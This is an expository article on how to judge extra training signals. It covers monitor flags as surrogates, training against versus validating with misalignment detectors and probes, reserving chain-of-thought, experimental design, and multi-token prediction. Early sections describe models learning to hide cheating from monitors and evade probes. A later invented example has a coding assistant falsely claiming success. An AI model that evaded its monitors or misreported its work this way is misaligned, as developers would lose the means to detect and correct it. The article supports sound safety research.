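Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to such a drug, then gave each of them either the drug or a placebo. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate (here, the irregular heartbeats) and a better surrogate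 goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The same thing can happen with a monitor's flags. In the invented example below, a coding model gives 1,000 answers before and after training that penalises flagged answers.

| | No penalty | Penalty, and Prentice's condition holds | Penalty, and the model learns to hide cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 400 | 50 | 50 |
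| Cheating among flagged answers | 360 | 45 | 45 |
| Cheating among unflagged answers | 30 of 600 | about 48 of 950 | 475 of 950 |
| Total cheating | 390 | about 93 | 520 |

In both penalty columns, flags fall from 400 to 50, and a flagged answer is still much more likely to be a cheat than an unflagged one. But cheating falls by three quarters in one column and rises by a third in the other. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to examine unflagged answers. In a random sample of 100, a careful reviewer would expect to find about 5 cheats if the condition holds and about 50 if the model has learned to hide its cheating.

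Prentice's condition applies to a particular treatment, so evidence that a surrogate works for one drug doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Similarly, a monitor may be a good surrogate for comparing two system prompts but a bad one for judging a model that was trained to avoid its flags. The condition is also hard to confirm, because testing it requires data on the true outcome, and a finite sample can refute it but can't prove that the treatment has no effect on that outcome except through the surrogate. A surrogate therefore saves work only when somebody has already done the slow work of measuring the true outcome for a similar treatment.

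### Selecting models with a check and training on it

Developers can add a check to the loss or reward, so that training pushes the model towards passing, or they can run it only on the finished model and discard the model if it fails. The second method also favours models that pass, so it may look like a weaker version of the first.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that the two differ in kind. He imagines a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails needs only a tiny change to its parameters to pass. If developers train with a penalty for failing, MacDermott expects training to make that change, so the chance that a passing model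 is aligned would be about 10%, the same as with no test. If they instead discard each model that fails and try another method at random, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule.

The 50% follows mathematically from his assumptions, but the 10% does not, as he says, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. An example with different numbers shows how much depends on that effect. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and a check passes 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Among 200 candidates, 95 sound and 20 unsound models pass, so a model that passes has a 95/115, or 83%, chance of being sound.

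Now suppose the developers train on the check, and unsound models learn to pass it 90% of the time. If training does nothing else, a model that passes has only a 51% chance of being sound. If training also raises the share of sound models to 80%, that chance is 81%.

| | Sound models among all candidates | Candidates that pass | Sound among those that pass | Sound among those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
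| Select with the check | 50% | 57.5% | 83% | 6% |
| Train on it; unsound models learn to pass | 50% | 92.5% | 51% | 33% |
| Train on it; more models also become sound | 80% | 94% | 81% | 67% |

Bayes' rule in its odds form separates the two effects of training:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound models ÷ pass rate of unsound models).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how well the check discriminates between sound and unsound models. It is 95/20 = 4.75 when the developers use the check only for selection, and 95/90 = 1.06 once they train on it. The check then barely discriminates, and nearly all of the 81% comes from the larger share of sound models. A failure is also weak evidence that a model is unsound, since two thirds of the models that fail are sound. To match the 83% from selection, training would have to raise the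 share of sound models from 50% to about 82%.

The pass rates after training are 92.5% in the bad case and 94% in the good one, so close that a developer could hardly tell from them whether the models are 51% or 81% likely to be sound. A second check, kept out of training, would make the two cases much easier to distinguish. Suppose it also passes 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones, its errors are unrelated to the first check's, and training on the first check did not affect it. It would then pass 57.5% of candidates in the bad case and 80% in the good one. The developer could detect that difference by testing a few dozen models, or sooner in small-scale trials of the training method. Models that pass both checks would be sound 83% of the time in the bad case and 95% in the good one. With these numbers, training on one check and reserving the other does at least as well as selecting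 with one check alone.

In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so selection would take between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one run cannot select, and more runs will not help if none of the candidates are sound. MacDermott's calculation also treats the training methods as independent draws. A commenter on his post objected that they are likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy enough that most methods work or so hard that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that selection helps only when some methods work and others don't. Selection also achieves very little with a weaker test and a lower base rate. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

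Real developers also adjust each run according to which earlier runs scored well, rather than drawing methods at random. MacDermott acknowledges that this can overfit to the check, though he thinks the problem is much smaller in practice than with direct training. Some uses lie in between. OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The flags need not enter the reward. But if a team keeps modifying a run until the flags disappear, it is optimising against them by hand, only more slowly than the training algorithm would, and the flag rate loses some of its value as evidence.

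### The dispute over reserving checks

MacDermott concludes that training on a misalignment detector is "doomed" and that developers should keep detectors for validation. The main reason to agree is that developers need some way to learn whether everything else they did worked. If they train on every check they have and the model then passes them all, they have no evidence left to tell whether it is well behaved or has just learned to pass. Those who want to reserve checks also worry that the checks will gradually become less informative. A developer might train on a model's reasoning for a minor reason, such as to make it tidier for customers, and later find that the reasoning no longer reveals serious misconduct.

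Developers most often propose to reserve the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, as the check that training does not optimise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines on the evidence the company believes developers should provide before they continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it. The recommendation does not show that every OpenAI run follows it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct pressure on it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a reward on the answer can still change how the model reasons. Developers therefore have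 to test whether the reserved check still works, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment.

The first argument for training on checks is that developers already do it. The ratings used as rewards in reinforcement learning are proxies for good behaviour, and training on them has made chatbots much more helpful and less harmful. A developer with a good description of the wanted behaviour would give up a lot by using it only for evaluation. In the arithmetic above, this amounts to claiming that training can raise the share of sound models by more than it damages the check.

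Strong and varied checks make the claim more plausible. A model can satisfy one weak detector with a superficial trick, but behaving well may be easier than finding ten tricks to satisfy ten detectors that test for different things. Timing may also matter, because a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour early in training, and the habits it forms then might persist once it can. Both points are conjectures about how training tends to go. The argument from variety also depends on the detectors failing for different reasons, which is hard to verify, especially if the developer has trained on all of them.

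A badly chosen check can make matters worse under either policy. Suppose the check rewards a model for reporting few mistakes. A mostly honest model will report its small failures and lose points, while a dishonest one will report none. If half the models are sound, and 60% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones pass, selecting a model that passes lowers the chance that it is sound from 50% to 40%.

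Some safety researchers oppose training on a model's internal activity because they want to keep interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as a test that training has not influenced. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who worked with Wong and Engels on the monitor study, replies that all training optimises some proxy. Developers currently accept training on behaviour, reject training on the chain of thought and mostly ignore internals, and he sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there. Internals might even make some properties easier to specify, such as whether the model acted well only because it knew it was being watched.

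Nanda expects this to work in some cases because training tends to take the easiest path to a higher reward. If the model can do well on a task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as the developers want, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. He therefore expects the best results where the aim is to steer the model towards one of two ways of succeeding at the same task.

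Nanda also distinguishes between fixed and retrained probes. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably still detect the property by training a new probe on the finished model. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps, the model may end up with no representation of the property that any probe can easily read. Nanda thinks repeated retraining would probably make the method more effective, but it is also the version that worries him most. He does not know whether a new probe would work after training against a fixed one, or how much harder a probe is to defeat when training uses its score but not its gradient. One commenter expects the score-only version to be worse, because the model might learn a general habit that evades many probes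 instead of a narrow trick against one.

The strongest objection to Nanda's position grants that no kind of evidence is special in principle, but holds that developers must still keep *some* kind out of training. Nanda does not reject this, but he doubts that interpretability is ready for the role, writing that "We don't have lie detectors that I trust". He is also defending research, and leaves open whether companies should use these techniques on their most advanced models. A commenter on his post criticised Goodfire, an interpretability company, for what looked like plans to sell that service to AI developers, though Nanda doubted this was its main plan. These positions are closer than they appear. An experiment that trains a small model against one probe and then tries several others would not use up any of the field's reserved checks on frontier models. It would also measure the two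 quantities the dispute depends on, which are how many more models become sound and how many unsound ones learn to pass the checks.

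## Designing the comparison and the decision rule

Once developers have an independent measure, they can use it to compare a model trained with the extra signal to one trained without it. A difference in scores between two such runs can have many causes besides the signal, and each step in the table below rules out one of them.

| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Give the baseline equal compute and tuning | The gain came from more computation or better settings |
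| Try several values of λ | The result reflects one lucky or unlucky weight |
| Compare models at equal main loss | The measure moved only because the model became weaker or stronger overall |
| Add a placebo signal with shuffled targets | Any disturbance to training would have done the same |
| Pair the random seeds | One group of runs had a luckier start or data order |
| Run the final test once | The developers kept the version that scored best by chance |

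### Equal compute and equal tuning

Research on multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several tasks at once, shows how much a weak baseline can mislead. The simplest method adds the tasks' losses with fixed weights. From about 2018, researchers proposed more complex optimisers that adjust the weights or gradients during training, and usually reported that these beat the simple sum.

In 2022 two teams repeated such comparisons with better baselines, and the advantage disappeared. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) gave the plain, equally weighted sum the standard protections against memorising that single-task models get, and the sum matched or beat the elaborate optimisers. The team suggests that many of these optimisers had worked partly by making memorisation harder. They also found that several earlier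 papers had reported scores on validation data, which makes overfitting easier.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into French and one other language. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a weight. With Chinese or German as the other language, every elaborate optimiser matched the best trade-offs from these simple runs, but none improved on them. The elaborate methods also needed a separate gradient for each task, which cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that computation instead for a model with four times as many layers improved both translations.

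Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated many such searches with slightly different starting points. The best result varied between searches with a standard deviation six to seven times as large as the variation between random seeds. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore lose by a margin much larger than the error bars, and running more seeds doesn't correct for poor tuning.

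Later work supports tuned weights more than equal ones. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) tested harder problems, including predicting 11 molecular properties. On that problem, equal weights did 136% worse on average than separate models for each property, while the best optimiser and a set of fixed weights both did 54% worse. However, the fixed weights came from an optimiser's run, so the paper did not show that a developer could have found them with little compute. *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good weights efficiently as a major open challenge.

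These studies were about combining tasks that all matter, not about whether to add an extra signal, but their lesson about baselines still applies. If developers try five values of λ with three learning rates each, they should also run 15 trials of the model without the signal, varying its learning rate, weight decay and other settings. When matching compute, they should include the compute used to produce the signal. Lin's oracle labels, for example, raised training compute by nearly half, and a fair baseline could have used that compute to train for longer.

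### A matched control in Reasoning Core

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) tested extra training data against a closely matched control. They wrote 50 programs that generate problems with checkable answers in areas such as logic, planning and mathematics. Their "main-only" models trained on web text and instruction data. In the other models, generated problems replaced 20% of the tokens, and the number of training updates stayed the same. Each pair of models shared a random seed, data order and optimiser settings. The problems could therefore produce a gain only if they were more useful than the data they replaced.

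Sileo and colleagues reported two separate scores. *Reasoning* averages four tests: DROP (reading a passage and calculating from it), LogiQA (logic), ARC-Challenge (school science) and the algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. *Retention* combines 47 subjects from MMLU (general knowledge) with the loss on DOLCI, the instruction data all the models were already training on. Retention would fall if a model improved at reasoning but lost broader abilities.

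They compared their collection with three others. The table shows the average change from main-only over five seeds for a model with 3 billion parameters. All changes are in points except the loss.

| Measure | Reasoning Core | Reasoning Gym | SynLogic | Procedural Warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | +8.6 | +6.1 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| LogiQA | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
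| BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic | +1.7 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| MMLU subjects | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| DOLCI loss (lower is better) | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.005 |

A developer who looked only at the DOLCI loss would have ranked the collections badly. SynLogic and Procedural Warmup lowered it most, but each worsened three of the four reasoning scores. The other collections also serve as a control, showing that adding just any generated problems is not enough.

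Part of the large gain on DROP may come from the models learning to answer in the right format, since DROP's answers are short, like those in Reasoning Core. Sileo and colleagues argue that a general drift towards short answers would have raised the loss on DOLCI, whose answers are long. That rules out a drift across all questions, but a model could still have learned to give short answers only where they help.

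### Sweeping λ and reading a frontier

Suppose that, with each method run at a single weight, method A gives a more capable model and method B a better-behaved one. Either method might be better, or the two might sit at different points on the same trade-off. To find out, developers run each method at several weights and compare the frontiers. A method is better wherever its frontier lies beyond the other's.

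In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used frontiers to compare ways of keeping a model aligned while it learns something new. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They wanted to confine the effect to medicine, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. They therefore measured task performance as the share of *bad* answers to medical questions, and general alignment as the share of acceptable answers to other questions.

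Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into the training data was meant to protect alignment, but it slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the examples more weight raised general alignment but reduced task performance, so the higher weight traded one for the other.

Two other methods reached better combinations. One added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities on the 300 examples move away from the original model's. The other, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Azarbal and colleagues plotted a curve for each method, so a lucky choice of weight alone cannot explain the advantage. They also report that other researchers independently found the KL penalty better than mixing on the same medical data.

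A second experiment gave less certain results. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. It became better at arithmetic but also more likely to agree with wrong answers. They tried to prevent this with examples of an assistant correcting users about capital cities. A method that removes conflicting parts of the task gradient had the best position on the plot. But it gave a single point instead of a curve because it had no obvious weight to vary, and the confidence intervals were wide with six seeds.

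A sweep of λ can also miss part of a frontier, because a weighted sum reaches only the points where the frontier bulges outwards. If the frontier has a dent, the results jump from one side to the other as λ changes. *AutoScale* notes this limit but reports that, in many large experiments, weighted sums did as well as more complex methods.

Developers should also plot held-out results. When Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, for which they had far fewer examples, the training losses showed a clear trade-off between the two languages. On held-out text the trade-off disappeared, and one sampling ratio was best for both.

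### Equal main loss

A model may behave better only because it is weaker. A coding model that has learned less may cheat less often because it hasn't yet discovered the flaw in its tests. If a monitor penalty also slows learning, cheating will fall for a reason unrelated to the monitor's information.

To check whether a penalty reduces cheating by slowing the model's learning, developers can compare the penalised model with one trained on the main loss alone that has the same held-out main loss, usually an earlier checkpoint from the baseline run. If that checkpoint cheats just as rarely, slower learning probably explains the penalty's effect. On a frontier plot, this means comparing behaviour at equal capability.

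Comparing models at equal loss should supplement the comparison at equal compute, not replace it. The earlier checkpoint used to match the loss has had less training, and two models with the same average loss can have different skills. Matching the losses also leaves out any increase in loss that the signal causes at equal compute, which developers have to accept if they use the signal.

### A placebo signal

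Random noise can improve a model, as random token replacement did in Chen and colleagues' experiments with scarce data. An extra loss could help in the same way, even if its targets carried no useful information.

A placebo tests whether the information in the signal matters. It keeps the loss, its weight and its cost, but shuffles the targets among the examples. For Lin's losses, each token would get another token's oracle label. For a monitor penalty, the developers would penalise the same share of answers, chosen at random. If only the real signal helps, its information matters. If both help equally, the developers could probably use something cheaper.

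Developers still need the ordinary baseline alongside the placebo, because shuffled targets can harm the model, and beating a harmful placebo proves very little. Shuffled targets are also harder to fit, so their gradients may stay large for longer. Developers may therefore have to adjust the placebo's weight so that its average gradient size is similar to the real signal's. They should also reshuffle the targets on every pass through the data, since a large model could otherwise memorise the wrong pairings.

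Multi-task researchers have used an optimiser that weights the tasks at random, which is something close to a placebo. In one of Gama and Grassi's experiments, a model had to classify one handwritten digit and reconstruct another. Two versions with random weights did about 10% worse than separate models for each task. Two methods that calculated their weights did about 14% worse, so comparing only those two methods with each other would have been misleading.

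### Paired seeds and sample size

The random seed sets the model's initial values and the order of its training data. If each run with the signal shares its seed with a baseline run, developers can analyse the differences within pairs. Write σ_A and σ_B for the standard deviations of the two groups' scores and ρ for the correlation between paired scores. The differences then have variance

σ² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

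Pairing therefore reduces the noise when ρ is positive, which happens if a lucky seed tends to help both models.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developers need about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 · σ²/δ²

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If σ and δ are both 0.5 points, the formula gives about eight pairs. It treats σ as known, however. A t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs about ten. Halving δ quadruples the number.

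The hard part is estimating σ, the standard deviation of the paired differences. With three pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it, even if the differences are normally distributed. Developers should therefore take σ from a larger pilot or from similar experiments. Adding seeds also can't correct for a test set that is too small or unrepresentative.

### An audit of 22 extra losses

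*Representation Without Reward* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how easily small experiments on many signals can produce an apparent winner. It audits 22 extra losses inspired by joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting internal representations instead of raw text or pixels. Some straighten the path a language model's representation follows from token to token. Others spread the representations out or train the model to predict later ones.

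Sengupta held nearly everything else fixed. Each comparison used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and training changed only a small set of added parameters while the original ones stayed frozen. The task was to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. An answer counted as correct only if it was identical to the reference, and each model answered 500 test questions. Most comparisons used three seeds.

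The audit tested separately whether a loss changed the model's representations and whether that change improved exact-match accuracy. Several losses clearly changed the representations. On the dataset with more room for improvement, the average angle between successive steps of the path was about 2.0 radians without an extra loss, and one family of path-straightening losses reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.4. These losses straightened the path as Sengupta designed them to, but the gains in accuracy were small and uncertain.

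The largest gain was 2.53 percentage points, from 50.67% to 53.20%. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.003, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the loss had no effect. The unpaired test on the same runs gave 0.16.

**Multiple comparisons.** Sengupta used a threshold of 0.10 for single tests. If 22 losses have no effect and their tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

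1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below the original threshold even if the tests are not independent. The *Holm* version compares the smallest p-value with the divided threshold and uses a looser threshold for each later one. The tests in the audit are not independent, because all the losses share three baseline runs. If those runs scored poorly by chance, every loss would look better than it is.

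Sengupta reports that no result survives either correction, but the paper's arithmetic does not support this for the 2.53-point gain, which has a p-value of 0.003. Sengupta gives no numerical threshold for this gain and refers only to the correction implied by the five rows for related losses, which would be 0.10/5 = 0.02. The p-value is below that, below 0.10/22 ≈ 0.0045, and below every corrected threshold printed for other groups of tests, the strictest of which is 0.0033. A correction at the 0.10 level would have to cover at least 34 tests to exclude the gain. The audit includes more than 50 paired tests, counting both datasets and the follow-up experiments, but Sengupta does not state a correction based on that total.

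A better reason for doubt is that the p-value of 0.003 depends on three paired differences being very close together, which can easily happen by luck. That p-value implies a standard deviation of only about 0.24 points, or roughly one test question. The published figures fit gains of 12, 12 and 14 questions out of 500. When Sengupta repeated the comparison in a later experiment, the gain was 2.00 points with a p-value of 0.090, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The gain may well be real, but six pairs of runs on one small model do not establish it.

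Another loss gained 2.73 points with its first seed, which would have made it look like the best, but its average gain over three seeds was 0.40.

The audit could have missed real gains. With a standard deviation of 1.1, detecting a 1-point gain takes about ten pairs by the formula, so three pairs would usually miss it. Sengupta also ran most losses at a single weight. One of them, at λ = 1, cut accuracy from 50.67% to 2.27%, and a smaller weight might have avoided the collapse. Exact match also rejects correct patterns that are written differently, so Sengupta recommends testing whether the patterns are equivalent. Sengupta also cites a study in which a similar straightening loss raised a planning system's success by 20% to 60%.

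Sengupta also designed a loss whose gradient was intended to agree with the main loss's gradient, and predicted that the average cosine similarity between the two gradients would exceed 0.20. It reached 0.186, higher than for any other loss measured, but accuracy rose by only 0.93 points (p = 0.48). When all the model's parameters were trained, with five seeds, the gains on the two datasets were 0.04 and 0.52 points. Because Sengupta had set the threshold beforehand, a similarity of 0.186 could not later be counted as a success.

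### One final test

Sileo and colleagues split BIG-Bench Hard to keep tuning separate from the final result, using its non-algorithmic language tasks for development and its algorithmic tasks for the final test. They also tried training on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that did best on the development set. Compared with training on the full collection, this improved the LogiQA score but worsened most others.

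The final comparison should use new seeds as well as new questions, because the chosen λ may have done well partly through lucky runs. If the developers see the result and then change the signal, that test becomes a development test for the next version, and they need a new final test.

### The decision rule

Even a well-run experiment doesn't say how much accuracy a given gain in honesty is worth. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of three optimisers changed with the importance given to each language. Developers should therefore set three limits before the final runs:

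- the largest acceptable price on the main metric
- the smallest worthwhile gain on the independent measure
- the largest acceptable increase in a named harm, which vetoes adoption if exceeded.

To check the price, developers need a *non-inferiority test*, which asks whether the loss is small enough to accept. An ordinary test that finds no significant loss can't answer this, since a small experiment may fail to detect even a large one. If d̄ is the average price over n pairs, s is the standard deviation of the differences and M is the limit, the signal passes when

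d̄ + t · s/√n < M.

The left side is the upper end of a confidence interval, with t taken from the t-distribution. The gain passes if its whole interval lies above the smallest worthwhile gain, and the harm passes if its whole interval lies below its limit. A measure fails if its whole interval lies on the wrong side of its limit, and is undecided if the interval contains the limit. Because all three must pass, the developers do not need to correct for running three tests. But when they plan the sample size, δ must be the distance between the effect they expect and the limit, not the distance from zero.

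Take an invented case. A coding assistant sometimes claims to have finished a task when it has not, so its developers add a reward for admitting unfinished work. They choose λ on development tasks and set these limits for the final test:

- The share of tasks solved may fall by at most 1 point.
- False claims of success, as a share of unsolved tasks, must fall by at least 3 points.
- False reports of failure, as a share of solved tasks, may rise by at most 2 points.

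They plan 12 pairs of runs, with 12 more if the result is undecided. Since they may look at the results twice, they use 97.5% intervals each time instead of 95%, which raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 9.5. They expect the usual metric to drop by 0.2 points, which is 0.8 points below the limit, and they estimate a standard deviation of 0.8 from pilot runs. The formula then gives about ten pairs, or 12 after allowing for a t-test.

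| Result after 12 pairs | Fall in tasks solved (limit 1) | Fall in false claims of success (minimum 3) | Rise in false reports of failure (limit 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) | Adopt |
| Price too high | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) | Reject at this λ |
| Gain too small | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | 0.8 (−1.1 to 2.7) | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) | Reject |
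| Harm too large | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 3.4 (2.7 to 4.1) | Reject |
| Price undecided | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.2) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) | Run 12 more pairs |

Each of the three measures can pass, fail or remain undecided, which makes 27 combinations. Adoption requires all three measures to pass. Any failure leads to rejection, which covers 19 combinations. The other seven have no failure but at least one undecided measure, so they require the extra runs.

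If the usual metric falls too much, a smaller λ may still work, but the developers must treat it as a new candidate and run a new final test. If the harm is too large, the model has learned to report failure too readily.

In the undecided case, the developers might use the 12 extra pairs and estimate a loss of 0.5 points on the usual metric, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. They would then adopt the new reward. If the estimate were 0.7, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.1, the result would still be undecided, and the developers should have agreed beforehand on what to do. Here they keep the existing model, because the new reward has not met the conditions they set for it. They record the result as inconclusive so that nobody later cites it as evidence that the reward failed.

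## Extra pretraining losses judged by next-token loss and by later tasks

Developers can rarely do a dozen paired runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from ordinary text, to test an extra loss. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained each ECHO model and each comparison model on 192 GPUs for about three days. Next-token loss is a convenient measure because training already computes it. Experiments with multi-token prediction suggest that judging by next-token loss can undervalue an extra loss, but also that conclusions drawn from benchmark scores instead can depend on a single test.

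### How multi-token prediction works

Researchers have trained models to predict several tokens at once since at least 2018, but the version that most later work builds on comes from Gloeckle and colleagues' 2024 paper. Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model has read "the cat". One training step works like this:

1. The trunk turns "the cat" into an internal representation.
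2. The ordinary output head uses that representation to predict the next token, "sat".
3. Each further head, usually a single layer of the same kind as those in the trunk, predicts a later token. The first predicts "on", the second "the" and the third "mat".
4. The training program combines the losses of all the heads and adjusts the heads and the trunk together.

With K further heads, Teoh writes the combined loss as

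L = L_next + λ · (L₁ + … + L_K)/K,

where L_next is the ordinary next-token loss and L₁ to L_K are the losses of the further heads.

Gloeckle and colleagues' heads work in parallel, so the head that predicts "mat" does not receive the preceding words "sat on the". DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, arranges the heads in sequence. During training, each head after the first also receives the token just before the one it predicts, so the head that predicts "on" receives "sat".

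After training, developers can discard the extra heads or keep them for speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, the heads draft several tokens, and the model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the text. An extra loss can improve either speed or accuracy without improving the other.

The further heads also increase the computation per training token, by 26% in Teoh's largest models, which had 1.2 billion parameters and three further heads. Teoh trained every model on the same amount of text, so the ordinary models used less computation. With equal computation, they would have trained on about a quarter more text.

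### ECHO and the argument from equal loss

Zhou and colleagues at Baidu published ECHO in October 2026. It reuses the model's own final layer, so it needs no separate heads, only a small added layer to bring in the previous token. The researchers reasoned that separate heads absorb much of what the trunk could learn from the extra loss. They compared ECHO with DeepSeek's design in models with 10 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, trained on 600 billion tokens.

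ECHO-3 and MTP-3 both learn to predict three further tokens, ECHO-3 with the shared layer and MTP-3 with three separate heads.

| Measure | MTP-3 | ECHO-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 1.676 | 1.682 |
| Loss on the first further token | 1.911 | 1.902 |
| Loss on the second further token | 1.992 | 2.002 |
| Loss on the third further token | 2.045 | 2.083 |
| Average score on 14 benchmarks | 35.38 | 36.36 |

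MTP-3 has the lowest next-token loss of the five models whose losses Zhou and colleagues compared, but ECHO-3 scores 0.97 points higher on the benchmarks. The extra loss does not predict this difference either, since MTP-3 is better than ECHO-3 at predicting two of the three further tokens.

ECHO-1.5, a version that needs less compute, predicts one, two or three further tokens at each training step, with the number chosen at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its losses on the second and third further tokens were 0.051 and 0.132 higher than ECHO-3's, yet its benchmark average was almost the same, at 36.34.

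Zhou and colleagues argue that similar next-token losses are "the premise of the comparison rather than its outcome", because both designs already optimise next-token loss. They reason that the extra loss acts as a constraint that makes the internal representation useful for later tokens too, so they expect the difference to appear in later tasks.

The first part of this argument is reasonable, since two models with nearly equal next-token loss are unlikely to differ on later tasks just because one predicts the next token better. But the losses happened to finish close together. Zhou and colleagues did not choose checkpoints to match them, so the gap might be larger with another model or loss weight.

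The second part is weaker. Zhou and colleagues describe the constraint as regularisation, which they say does not show up in the loss it constrains. That may be true of the training loss, which is what they report, but regularisation can lower held-out loss, as altering the training examples did in the experiments with scarce data. They would need to compare held-out losses too.

The argument also cannot establish that multi-token prediction is worth using, because all six models use some form of it. If next-token loss cannot be used to choose between the two designs, the case for ECHO's accuracy depends on the benchmarks.

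### Where ECHO's 0.97 points come from

ECHO-3's average score is 0.97 points higher than MTP-3's, but recalculating the average from the published scores shows that this lead depends largely on a few tests. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ECHO-3 scores 50.02 and MTP-3 scores 40.18. That difference alone accounts for 0.70 of the 0.97 points.

| Benchmarks included | ECHO-3's average lead over MTP-3 |
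|---|---|
| All 14 | +0.97 |
| All except BBH | +0.29 |
| All except BBH and HumanEval+ | −0.09 |
| All except BBH and five scores from an internal platform | −0.15 |

HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems, so ECHO-3's lead of 4.88 points on it equals eight problems. The five scores in the last row, for MATH, MBPP+ and three tests of factual knowledge, come from an internal evaluation platform. Zhou and colleagues have not published the platform's rules for extracting and judging answers, so outsiders can't reproduce these scores exactly.

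These recalculations check sensitivity and don't give a fairer estimate, because removing the most favourable results will shrink any lead. Some evidence for ECHO-3 also doesn't depend on BBH, since it leads on 10 of the 14 benchmarks, with a median lead of 0.76 points. However, it is 3.3 points behind on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 3.0 behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

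The BBH gap looks more like a poor score for MTP-3 than a good one for ECHO-3. The other five models scored between 46.4 and 50.0, including MTP-1, the version of MTP-3 that predicts only one further token. If MTP-3 had matched MTP-1's 46.91, ECHO-3's overall lead would have been 0.49. MTP-3 may reason worse, or some of its answers may have exceeded BBH's length limit or been in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Reading the answers would help to tell these explanations apart.

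MTP-3's low BBH score also affects one of the paper's main claims, that ECHO gains more than the DeepSeek design from predicting further ahead. Predicting three further tokens instead of one raised ECHO's average by 0.63 points and the DeepSeek design's by 0.16. Without BBH, the DeepSeek design gains more (0.70 points, compared with 0.39 for ECHO), which is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues concluded.

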